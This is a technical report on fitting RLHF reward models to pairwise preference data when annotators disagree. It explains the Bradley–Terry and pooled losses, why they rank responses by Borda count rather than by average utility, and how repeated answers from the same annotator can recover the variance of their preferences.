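# Training reward models when each annotator makes several comparisons and annotators disagree

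## Preference data and the standard reward-model loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much people would value the response. AI developers use reward models to train language models because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

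Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the method that most later work follows. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on the choices. The reward model was a language model that could already write summaries, with one new layer added to output a number. They then trained a summariser to increase that number, with a penalty for producing text too different from the kind the reward model had seen. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

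The standard reward-model loss treats every comparison as evidence about one shared set of preferences. But people's preferences differ, and most annotators judge more than one pair. One person's answers, taken together, therefore contain information about what that person wants, which the standard loss does not use.

### The comparison record

A comparison is one annotator's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The annotator may be a paid worker or a visitor to a website. Each record contains the annotator, the prompt, the two responses and the choice. In the sample record that OpenAI published with the Reddit data, a code identifies the worker, and a number gives the worker's confidence in the choice.

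*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading scale. On its public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Later evidence from the same site supports this choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but among those who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Votes for the better answer therefore seem to keep their meaning over time better than votes that neither answer is good enough.

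About 36% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues examined were ties or "both are bad". A data format that records only a winner cannot represent these votes, so developers either drop them or count a tie as half a win for each side.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Call the number that stands for how much one person values a response that person's utility for it. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference in utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, write it for a single person i, in effect, as

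P(i prefers A to B) = σ(β · (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The factor β is the inverse temperature, and a higher β makes the answers more consistent. With β = 1, a person who values both responses equally picks A half the time. If they value A one unit more than B, the probability of picking A rises to 0.731, and if they value it three units more, to 0.953.

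The probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding ten to every utility doesn't change them, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Aiyer and Shao therefore treat β as known, and reward-model training normally sets it to 1. The difference between two scores is then the log odds that the first response is preferred.

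The rest of this report uses one numerical example. Suppose 70% of people value response A one unit less than response B, so that each of them picks A with probability 0.269. The other 30% value A three units more than B and pick it with probability 0.953. A's average utility is higher than B's by 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2, yet A wins only 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.953 = 47.4% of single comparisons.

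### The pooled loss and one training step

The standard loss adds up a penalty over every comparison in the dataset. In the notation of Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, it is

L(φ) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator chose, y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, and r the score from a reward model with weights φ. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which statisticians know as cross-entropy. Nothing in the formula refers to the annotator, hence the name "pooled loss". Chiang and colleagues fit a loss of the same form to rank models on the Arena leaderboard, but they give each language model one fixed coefficient. A reward model computes its score from the text and can therefore score responses that nobody has judged.

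Suppose the reward model scores response A at 0.5 and response B at 0, and an annotator picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.378, so the loss is 0.974. The derivative of the loss is −0.622 with respect to B's score and +0.622 with respect to A's, where 0.622 is one minus the probability of the choice. If the two scores could be adjusted directly, a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 would raise B to 0.062 and lower A to 0.438. The model would then give B a probability of 0.407, and the loss would drop to 0.898. In a real network, the same factor of 0.622 multiplies the gradient of the score difference with respect to the weights. Because all responses share those weights, the step also changes the scores of other responses.

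In another comparison of the same pair, an annotator chooses A. Each score moves back by 0.041, which leaves A ahead by 0.457. The size of the move depends on how improbable the answer was under the model. It is the same whether one wavering person gave both answers or two people with opposite tastes gave one each. Over many comparisons of a pair, the updates cancel once the predicted probability of choosing A matches A's share of the votes.

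### Four kinds of multiple answers

"Several comparisons" can mean four different things in this literature, and a method built for one of them may be useless on another.

Aiyer and Shao build their theory on repeated comparisons, in which an annotator judges the same two responses to the same prompt many times. The share of times a person picks A estimates that person's choice probability, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a utility gap. In the running example, twenty answers from someone in the majority would include about five choices of A, against about nineteen from someone in the minority. A single answer separates the two groups poorly, since a majority member picks A more than a quarter of the time. Repeating a comparison gives no information about the person's view of any other response. The method also assumes that each answer is independent, which fails if people remember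 and repeat their earlier answers. Such data are rare. Chen and colleagues found 3,437 cases in which the same two models were judged under the same Arena identifier more than a month apart, but visitors write their own prompts, so the responses they compared would usually have been new.

Far more often, one person judges several different pairs. If someone picks the shorter response on ten prompts in a row, that is good evidence that they prefer short responses. The same ten choices from ten different people could reflect a shared taste or a mixture of tastes. If the first person then picks a longer response on an eleventh prompt, the data alone cannot show whether that choice was a mistake or a real exception, because they judged that pair only once. Pooling evidence across prompts requires an assumption about how a person's utilities are related across prompts, for instance that people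 fall into a few types.

An annotator can also rank several responses to one prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the loss by that number. Six pairs from a ranking hold less information than six separate judgements, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C cannot rank C above A. Four responses have only 24 possible strict orders, whereas six separate choices have 64 possible outcomes. A ranking therefore hides the inconsistencies that would show how noisy the annotator is.

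The annotation interface determines how much of an annotator's ranking is recorded. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead asked annotators to choose the best of four responses for their Community Alignment dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's ratings supply pairs from all the responses and a margin for each pair, whereas a single best choice leaves the order of the other three responses unknown. A choice among four therefore gives three usable pairs instead of six, all with the same winner.

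Finally, several people may judge one pair. The dataset MultiPref has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *PrivacyAlign* that two annotators of the same pair agreed 78.1% of the time in a smaller collection about privacy. Even the researchers on the Reddit project agreed only 73% of the time, so disagreement on about a quarter of judgements is ordinary. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turns such votes into soft labels, which are training targets equal to the share of annotators who preferred a response. With four votes and no ties, a soft label can take only five values. More votes would make the label more precise but wouldn't show why annotators disagreed. A 47.4% share for A could come from the split population of the running example or from a crowd in which every person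 is nearly indifferent.

One dataset can combine these designs. MultiPref's 227 annotators gave about 184 answers each, on average, so a researcher can compare one person's answers across pairs and different people's answers on the same pair.

### How many answers per person, and who can link them

The number of answers per person varies by a factor of more than a thousand between datasets in common use.

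| Dataset | People | Answers per person | Annotator identifiers | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 2.7 votes (mean) | In some releases | Chiang and colleagues |
| PRISM, filtered | 1,287 | about 6 dialogues (mean) | Yes | Cai and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 184 annotations (mean) | Yes | *ResponseRank* |
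| Reddit TL;DR, filtered | 40 | about 3,750 pairs (mean) | Yes | Cai and colleagues |

The Arena count is 243,329 votes, and a few heavy users pull up the mean. In the longer log that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes analyzed. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started from 33,000 Arena conversations by 13,383 users. It kept users with at least five pairs, then kept only questions where personal taste could matter and pairs on which automated judges disagreed, which left 131 users.

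PRISM's figure of six dialogues understates what each person contributed, since a dialogue can have several turns and each turn several responses. Zhang and colleagues count a median of 19 comparisons per annotator. The Reddit figure of 3,750 pairs is far more than an ordinary user would judge, so Cai and colleagues cut the training data to 100 or 150 pairs per person. Their filtered total, about 150,000 pairs, is well above the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues announced. The difference may arise because the published files include later batches meant mainly for evaluation.

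Sources conflict on whether Arena publishes identifiers. *PEARL* lists it as having none that persist, but LMSYS (2023), which ran the site, released 33,000 conversations with the full text, the vote and an anonymised user ID. The log used by Chen and colleagues is much larger, at 1.8 million votes, and also has hashed identifiers, but it contains no prompts or answers, so it cannot be used to train a reward model that reads text. Its identifiers come from network addresses, so a household could appear as one voter and a traveller as several.

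OpenAssistant, a volunteer-built dataset, includes user IDs, though *PEARL* puts the median at fewer than five contributions per user. Anthropic's HH, a widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, does not include them, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the release which comparisons came from the same annotator. The loss is considerable because the average annotator made more than a thousand comparisons. HH has 169,352 in total, from 115 annotators by Zhang and colleagues' count or 143 by Chiang and colleagues'.

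HelpSteer2's creators first released only mean scores and later added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), but the annotations still lack annotator IDs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each annotation's position in the record as a substitute, but acknowledges that this does not identify the annotators. UltraFeedback, another common training set, has no human annotators. Chiang and colleagues classify it as a synthetic approximation of human preferences.

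Annotator identifiers help only if the responses differ in ways people care about. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, no response in the set expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on economic and physical security, even though many people in their surveys preferred such responses. Two annotators with opposed values may judge such a set identically. For the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers therefore prompted a model to write contrasting responses. They also had at least ten people judge the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

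Researchers judge a loss function on such data by accuracy, calibration and stability. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Cai and colleagues compute it for each person before averaging, so that prolific annotators do not dominate. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, for one person or for the population. If a model is well calibrated, responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. Stability is how little the fitted model changes when developers retrain it with different random seeds, batches or samples of annotators.

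## What a reward model learns when it ignores who answered

When there are only two responses to score, a reward model trained with the pooled loss learns to predict A's share of the votes, which is 47.4% in the running example. The log odds of that share are −0.104, so even with unlimited data the model scores A 0.104 below B. A language model trained to maximise this score would therefore learn to give B, although A's average utility is 0.2 higher.

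*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses average utility as the standard for a single reward that has to serve everyone. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the same standard but proposes a different way of fitting the reward.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry people

With a third response, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the population's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for any responses X, Y and Z, the log odds of X beating Y plus those of Y beating Z equal those of X beating Z. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of people who each obey this rule can break it. One of their examples of this has two equally common types of people and three responses, here called X, Y and Z.

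| Response | Utility, first type | Utility, second type | Average utility | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | – | 49.8% | 57.5% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.2% | – | 52.0% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 42.5% | 48.0% | – |

The log odds are −0.008 for X over Y and 0.082 for Y over Z. If the population chose like a single Bradley–Terry annotator, the log odds of X over Z would be 0.073, and X would beat Z 51.8% of the time. X actually beats Z 57.5% of the time.

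Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, minimizing the pooled loss gives the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs in the table are equally common, the best scores are about 0.097 for X, 0.030 for Y and −0.127 for Z. These scores imply that X beats Y 51.7% of the time, although annotators actually choose Y over X slightly more than half the time.

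In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered data. The scores converged to the same target in both cases, so more data improves the estimate of the best-fitting scores but does not remove the misfit.

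They also give a condition under which the fit is exact. It is enough that, for a given prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response are statistically independent. Write p₊(y) for the frequency of y among chosen responses and p₋(y) for its frequency among rejected ones. The odds that y beats y′ are then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / ( p₊(y′) p₋(y) ),

which is the Bradley–Terry form with log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ) as the score of y. A developer who generates good and bad responses separately can meet the condition by design. Someone who makes each good response by editing the bad one violates it badly, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may not fit.

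The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a dataset has only two responses, choosing A always means rejecting B, so the two are completely dependent, but a Bradley–Terry model still fits any vote share strictly between 0 and 1. When annotators have compared all three pairs of three responses, a more direct test is to check whether the log odds add up. Even an exact fit guarantees only correct choice probabilities. In the running example, the model fits exactly but ranks the responses contrary to their average utility.

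### Why the ranking follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled scores rank responses by their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn from the data. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way. Shirali and colleagues restate the result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

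The argument starts from the training step described earlier. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pushes on the score of every response a cancel out, which means that

Σ D(c) · σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = Σ D(c) · p(a, c).

Both sums run over the alternatives c. D(c) is the frequency of c in the data, and p(a, c) is the share of the population's choices between a and c that go to a. The left-hand side is the win rate the model predicts for a against the alternatives, and the right-hand side is the Borda count of a. On both sides, a response paired with itself counts as half a win.

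The logistic function always increases, so if r(a) is higher than r(b), the model predicts a higher win rate for a than for b against every alternative, and therefore a higher average. Since predicted and actual averages are equal, a also has the higher Borda count. Conversely, if a has the higher Borda count, r(a) is higher than r(b).

In the table's population, with all pairs equally common, X wins 53.6% of its comparisons, Y 51.1% and Z 45.2%. The fitted scores have the same order. They overstate X's chances against Y and understate its chances against Z by the same amount, so the errors cancel in X's average win rate.

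Developers often add a penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when one response always wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a multiple of the score r(a) to the left-hand side. That term also rises with the score, so the order of the responses stays the same.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that can take any value for each response, and pairs of responses drawn independently from one distribution. These assumptions fit real datasets poorly. Many prompts have only one pair of responses, so the theorem applies to a real reward model only insofar as the network treats similar responses alike. If strong responses are mostly compared with other strong responses, the fitted model still matches each response's win rate against the responses it was compared with, but those differ from one response to another, so the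 ordering argument no longer works. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that correlated pairs can also worsen the worst-case loss of average utility.

Borda count can disagree with average utility even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pairing. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and the second beats the third by 90% to 10%. The first therefore wins 60% of its comparisons overall, but the second wins 65%, so a reward model trained with the pooled loss gives the second response the highest reward.

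### The curvature of the logistic function

The reversal in the running example happens because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing an answer doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of preference. The minority's three-unit preference for A puts its chance of picking A 0.453 above one half, while the majority's one-unit preference for B puts its chance of picking A 0.231 below. The minority's preference is three times as strong but shifts the probability less than twice as far. Weighted by group size, the minority's shift toward A is 0.3 × 0.453 = 0.136 and the majority's shift toward B is 0.7 × 0.231 = 0.162, so B wins.

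If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility differences, votes would track average utility. Gölz and colleagues point to an earlier model in which each user votes for an option with probability equal to its utility to that user, so the vote count is an unbiased estimate of total utility. With the logistic function, vote counts don't reliably track utility in this way because the curve flattens towards 0 and 1.

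Shirali and colleagues express the effect as an approximation. With d for one person's utility gap and m for its average over the population,

average of σ(d) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · Var(d).

When m is positive, the second derivative σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote share down towards one half. In the running example, σ(0.2) is 0.550 and the variance is 3.36, which gives an estimate of 0.508. The correction has the right sign but is too small to put B ahead. The rest of the fall to 0.474 comes from terms the approximation leaves out, including one for how lopsided the split is.

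Lopsidedness matters in the exact theory too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (with a mild further condition). The difference between the deviations for any two responses is then symmetric around zero. The running example doesn't meet these conditions, because the gap between A and B is 1.2 below its average for 70% of people and 2.8 above it for the other 30%, which is not symmetric.

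The same flattening can favour a response that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader who judge summaries by length. The first type assigns short, medium and long summaries utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the second assigns 4, 1 and 0, and the third assigns 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. Given a medium and a long summary, the second and third types each choose the medium one with probability 0.731, and the first type does so with probability 0.047. The medium summary is therefore chosen 50.3% of the time on average, and by symmetry it does equally well against a short one. As a result, it receives the highest pooled score despite having the lowest average utility. Its lead is only 0.013, which would have little influence on a language model trained with a strong penalty for changing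 its behaviour.

Giving less weight to strong feelings can do harm, but it is sometimes prudent. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Pooled training would remove this information from the chatbot's answers, even though it matters a great deal to a minority and only slightly inconveniences everyone else. But they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

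### Sensitivity to the sampled responses

Average utility depends only on people and responses. Borda count also depends on what each response is compared with, so the choice of responses to show annotators can change the ranking even with unlimited data.

In the population in the table, a small change in how often Z appears can reverse the order of X and Y. When X and Y are equally common and Z makes up 2% of responses, Y's narrow lead over X in their direct comparisons puts it first, with a Borda count of 50.14% against 50.05%. When Z makes up 4%, X comes first with 50.20% against 50.18%. X does better against Z than Y does (57.5% against 52.0%), so each additional comparison with Z helps X more. The order changes when Z reaches about 3.7% of the data, even though Y has the highest average utility throughout.

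These margins are so small that sampling noise in a finite dataset would obscure them. When all three responses are equally common, however, X's lead in the share of comparisons won against the other responses widens to 2.5 percentage points. The result also depends on how consistently people choose. Shirali and colleagues report that halving the inverse temperature, with the three responses still equally common, returns Y to first place even though nobody's utilities have changed.

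Near-duplicate responses can distort the data in the same way. A language model may produce many responses that differ by only a word or two, and each copy adds another opponent of the same kind. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding such copies can substantially change the standard fit, which penalizes large scores. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted version's. Weighting makes the ranking less dependent on duplication, but the ranking still follows a weighted win rate rather than average utility.

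### How often the ranking would change in practice

To see whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They grouped respondents by political leaning and treated each group as one type. They estimated each group's utilities from the share of its members who picked each answer, then used these utilities to calculate Borda counts. Finally, they started with every answer appearing equally often as an alternative and searched for the smallest change in these frequencies that would alter the Borda ranking.

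Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%) and could alter the top answer for 136 (9%). Half of the cases required moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When answers were sampled equally often, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while average utility favoured "not at all likely". Moving 20% of the probability changed the Borda winner.

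The 20% figure counts questions for which some sampling distribution would change the ranking, but real data collection may not produce that distribution. Survey answers also differ from chatbot responses, and grouping people by party hides disagreement within each party. Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking for most questions, which Shirali and colleagues attribute to the groups giving similar answers.

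In a second experiment, they took prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH dataset and replaced the human choices with those of three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs (85.4% to 92.3% over five training runs). The pooled loss usually ordered a pair correctly, even though the types' tastes directly conflicted. Some of the remaining errors would come from ordinary training error rather than pooling.

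### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Even a better loss function cannot recover average utility from the same records without further assumptions. A nearly indifferent crowd, in which everyone values A 0.104 less than B, would produce the same 47.4% share as the split population in the running example. Average utility favours A in the split population and B in the indifferent one. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give both populations the same ranking, so it will be wrong about one of them.

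Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind, for people who always choose the response they value more. Procaccia and colleagues extended it to Bradley–Terry annotators and showed that the error in the estimated utilities can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators and unlimited data. Suppose response A wins two-thirds of the votes against response B. If both annotators pick A with probability 0.667, the average utility gap between A and B is 0.69. If one picks A with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.334, the average gap is about 3.1. As the first annotator approaches certainty, the average gap grows without limit while the vote share stays at two-thirds.

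Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers any number of responses and any continuous link between utility and choice. It rests on three premises:

1. Each comparison comes from a randomly drawn person, and nothing links it to that person's other answers.
2. The chance of choosing a response changes continuously with the utility gap and is one half when the gap is zero.
3. For every possible population, the method must find the average-utility ranking more often than chance would, by some fixed margin. The number of comparisons it needs may depend on the average utilities but not on how individual utilities vary around them.

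We can multiply everyone's utilities in any population by a large number and keep the averages unchanged by adding enough indifferent people. With a factor of 100, the running example becomes a population in which 0.7% of people value A 100 units less than B, 0.3% value it 300 units more, and 99% are indifferent. The average gap is still 0.2, but A now wins 49.8% of comparisons. As the factor grows, any fixed number of comparisons becomes indistinguishable from coin tosses.

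The third premise requires the method to still favour A. But if every preference in the original population were reversed, the construction would produce the same coin tosses, and the method would have to favour B. The method cannot give each answer more than half the time on identical data. With more responses, the same conflict arises among all the possible rankings.

Ruling out extreme utilities does not fix the method. The third premise is the most open to dispute, since nobody expects people to have utility gaps of 300 units, but the two populations that both give A 47.4% of the vote have gaps of at most three units. Assuming that people fall into a small number of types may help more. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work can identify such mixtures if there are enough responses to compare. More responses do not always help, though, because the three types of summary reader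 produce exactly the same choices as a single person who values medium summaries 0.013 more than the others.

Shirali and colleagues also show that no method that minimises a sum of losses over separate anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate even the variance of people's utility gaps, which would be enough to calculate the correction in their approximation. Such a sum depends on the population only through the share of people who choose each response, and many different variances are compatible with the same share.

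## What several answers from one person reveal

Asking people the same question twice recovers some of the information that anonymous records lose. Suppose everyone in the running example compares A with B twice, and each person's two answers are independent draws from that person's own preferences. The share of people who pick A both times is 0.7 × 0.269² + 0.3 × 0.953² = 32.3%. In the nearly indifferent crowd, where everyone picks A with probability 0.474, it would be 0.474² = 22.5%. Pairs of answers can therefore distinguish two populations that look identical in single comparisons. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person. If a developer counted the second answers as extra votes, A's share would stay at 47.4% in both populations.

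### Agreement with oneself and with others

Each person has some probability p of picking A. The average of p² over the population is the share of people who pick A twice. If everyone had the same p, that share would equal the square of the average p. The difference between the two, 0.098 in the running example, is the variance of p, which is zero only if everyone has the same p.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, arrive at the same quantity by comparing two rates of disagreement. Two people drawn at random from the running example disagree about A and B 49.9% of the time, while one person asked twice gives two different answers 30.2% of the time. The gap of just under 20 points is exactly twice the variance of p, whether or not people follow the Bradley–Terry model. A small study could detect this gap. Of 100 people who answered twice, about 70 would give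 the same answer both times, compared with about 50 in a uniform crowd, with a standard error of under five people.

The gap measures any stable difference between people, whatever its source. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, two annotators who read the instructions differently will disagree just as persistently as two with different values. Repeats also cannot show whether someone who wavers has weak preferences or none. If the interface forces a choice, a person with no view may answer at random, and their answers will look the same as those of someone who sees merits in both responses. Researchers have to let annotators abstain to find out how many have no view.

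### Each further answer adds one moment

The argument extends to any number of answers. If a person answers d times, the chance of a particular sequence with w choices of A is p^w (1 − p)^(d − w), a polynomial in p of degree d. Its average over the population therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², ..., p^d, which are the first d moments of p. The answers also determine each of these moments, because the average of p^k is the share of people whose first k answers all favour A. So d answers per person reveal the first d moments of p and nothing else about its distribution, however many people take part.

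The first two moments are not enough to rank A and B in the running example. The table compares the example's population with a second population, split into equal halves, that gives the same results when each annotator gives one or two answers.

| | Running example | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer B | 70%, by 1 unit | 50%, by 1.65 units |
| People who prefer A | 30%, by 3 units | 50%, by 1.31 units |
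| Pick A in one answer | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Pick A in both of two | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Pick A in all of three | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Average utility of A minus B | +0.20 | −0.17 |

A third answer separates them. If the population consists of exactly two types, three answers even determine everything about it. Call the three percentages in the table m₁, m₂ and m₃. The two types' values of p are the solutions of

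p² − s·p + t = 0, where s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) and t = s·m₁ − m₂.

In the running example, s is 1.222 and t is 0.256, which recovers the probabilities 0.269 and 0.953. The size of each group then follows from m₁. With K types there are 2K − 1 unknowns (K probabilities and K − 1 group sizes), and 2K − 1 answers per person determine them.

The solution is sensitive to error, though. If sampling noise lowered the share of people who pick A three times from 27.3% to 26.8%, the estimated average gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.08.

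### Correcting the likelihood for variance

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers to repair the loss rather than to reconstruct the population. Their starting point is the approximation described earlier, which requires the variance of people's utility gaps. To estimate that variance, they train a second network on pairs of comparisons made by the same person. It learns the probability J that one person will answer both comparisons in a given way. The variance estimate is then

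V = ( J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ) / σ′(m)²,

where J₁ is the probability that a person picks A both times, J₂ the probability of picking A and then B, and m the average utility gap. Since J₁ + J₂ is the probability of picking A once, the numerator is the variance of p. The denominator converts it into units of utility, because near m a small change in utility changes the probability by σ′(m) times as much.

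The two comparisons in each training pair can involve different prompts, so ordinary data with annotator identifiers is enough. But the formula uses J for pairs in which the same comparison appears twice. If annotators rarely repeated a comparison, the network has to extrapolate to those pairs.

The corrected loss replaces the usual probability σ(h) with

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V,

where h is the model's current estimate of the utility gap and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives back the standard loss. Shirali and colleagues apply this to DPO, but the same formula works for a reward model if h is the difference between two scores.

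The correction fails on the running example. With the true variance of 3.36, the earlier calculation predicted a 50.8% share for A, but the actual share is 47.4%. The variance estimated from pairs of answers is only 1.60, because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences, and using it raises the prediction to 53.0%. During training, the model adjusts the gap between the scores until its prediction matches the votes. Starting from equal scores, it ends up with A 0.17 below B, which is further from the truth than the pooled loss's result of 0.104 below. With the true variance, A would end up 0.50 below B.

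The value −0.17 matches, to two decimals, the true average gap in the table's second population, because that population produces the same pairs of answers. The approximation keeps only the mean and variance, so it works best when people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically and not too widely.

The correction did better in a simulation by Shirali and colleagues, who arranged 40 possible responses in a circle and created three equally common types of user, whose favourite responses lay ten steps apart. Standard DPO preferred the middle type's favourite, although average utility was highest near the other two. The corrected version already preferred the outer responses at α = 1, and larger values brought it closer to the optimum. But a value chosen on one population may be wrong for another. In the running example, α = 3 would put A 0.45 ahead, which at least has the right sign. It would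 also put A 0.45 ahead in the second population, where B has the higher average utility.

### Four ways to turn repeats into utilities

Aiyer and Shao determine how many repeats are needed to rank responses correctly by average utility, without assuming anything about how many types of people there are. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the inverse temperature β is known. A person's utilities on different tasks can be entirely unrelated, so only repeats of the same comparison help. Let ε be the smallest difference in average utility that the method must resolve, and let d be the smallest number of repeats that suffices when the number of people can be as large as necessary.

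The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap by maximum likelihood and average the estimates. If A wins W of d comparisons, the estimate is the log odds of W/d divided by β, cut off at −1 and 1 because no true gap can be larger. The cut-off causes a bias. For someone whose true gap is 1, the estimate falls below 1 when A happens to win too rarely, but it cannot rise above 1 when A wins too often. The average error is of order 1/√d, and adding people does not reduce it. Aiyer and Shao construct a population in which about a third of people have a gap of 1 and the rest a gap of −½, so the positive and negative gaps nearly cancel. In that population, the bias reverses the ranking unless d is at least of order 1/ε².

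Their second estimator drops the cut-off and replaces logarithms with harmonic numbers:

( H_W − H_(d−W) ) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

It works because the log odds of p can be written as an infinite series,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ ( p^k − (1 − p)^k ) / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and the expected value of H_W − H_(d−W) is exactly the first d terms. The omitted terms shrink exponentially. With β = 1, the error is at most 0.022 after ten repeats and 0.0005 after twenty. The number of repeats therefore only has to grow like log(1/ε).

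A third method keeps the cut-off estimates but corrects them with a lookup table. For each possible number of wins, a linear program chooses a replacement value, so that the expected result is within ε/8 of the truth whatever the person's real gap is. The replacement values can undo the bias because they can lie outside the range from −1 to 1. This method also needs on the order of log(1/ε) repeats, but Aiyer and Shao can guarantee its accuracy only with more people than the harmonic estimator requires.

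The fourth estimator randomises how often each person answers. It uses the fact that p^k is the probability that the first k answers all favour A. For each person, the method draws a number K, with probability ρ^(k−1)/k that K is at least k, up to a limit d. It asks the question K times and computes

(1/β) · Σ ( a_k − b_k ) / ρ^(k−1), summed over k = 1, …, K,

where a_k is 1 if the first k answers all favour A, b_k is 1 if they all favour B, and both are otherwise 0. Dividing by ρ^(k−1) compensates for the people whom the method stopped asking earlier, so the expected value is the same as for the harmonic estimator. The limit d still has to grow like log(1/ε), but the average number of questions does not grow beyond a constant. At the setting used in the experiments (β = 1, ρ = 0.866), more than half of the people answer only once, and the average stays below 2.4.

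### Why fewer repeats cannot be enough

The proof that log(1/ε) is the best possible rate again uses moments. If two populations share the first d moments of p, then d answers per person have the same distribution in both, so any method must rank A first equally often in both. Aiyer and Shao need two such populations in which average utility favours opposite responses.

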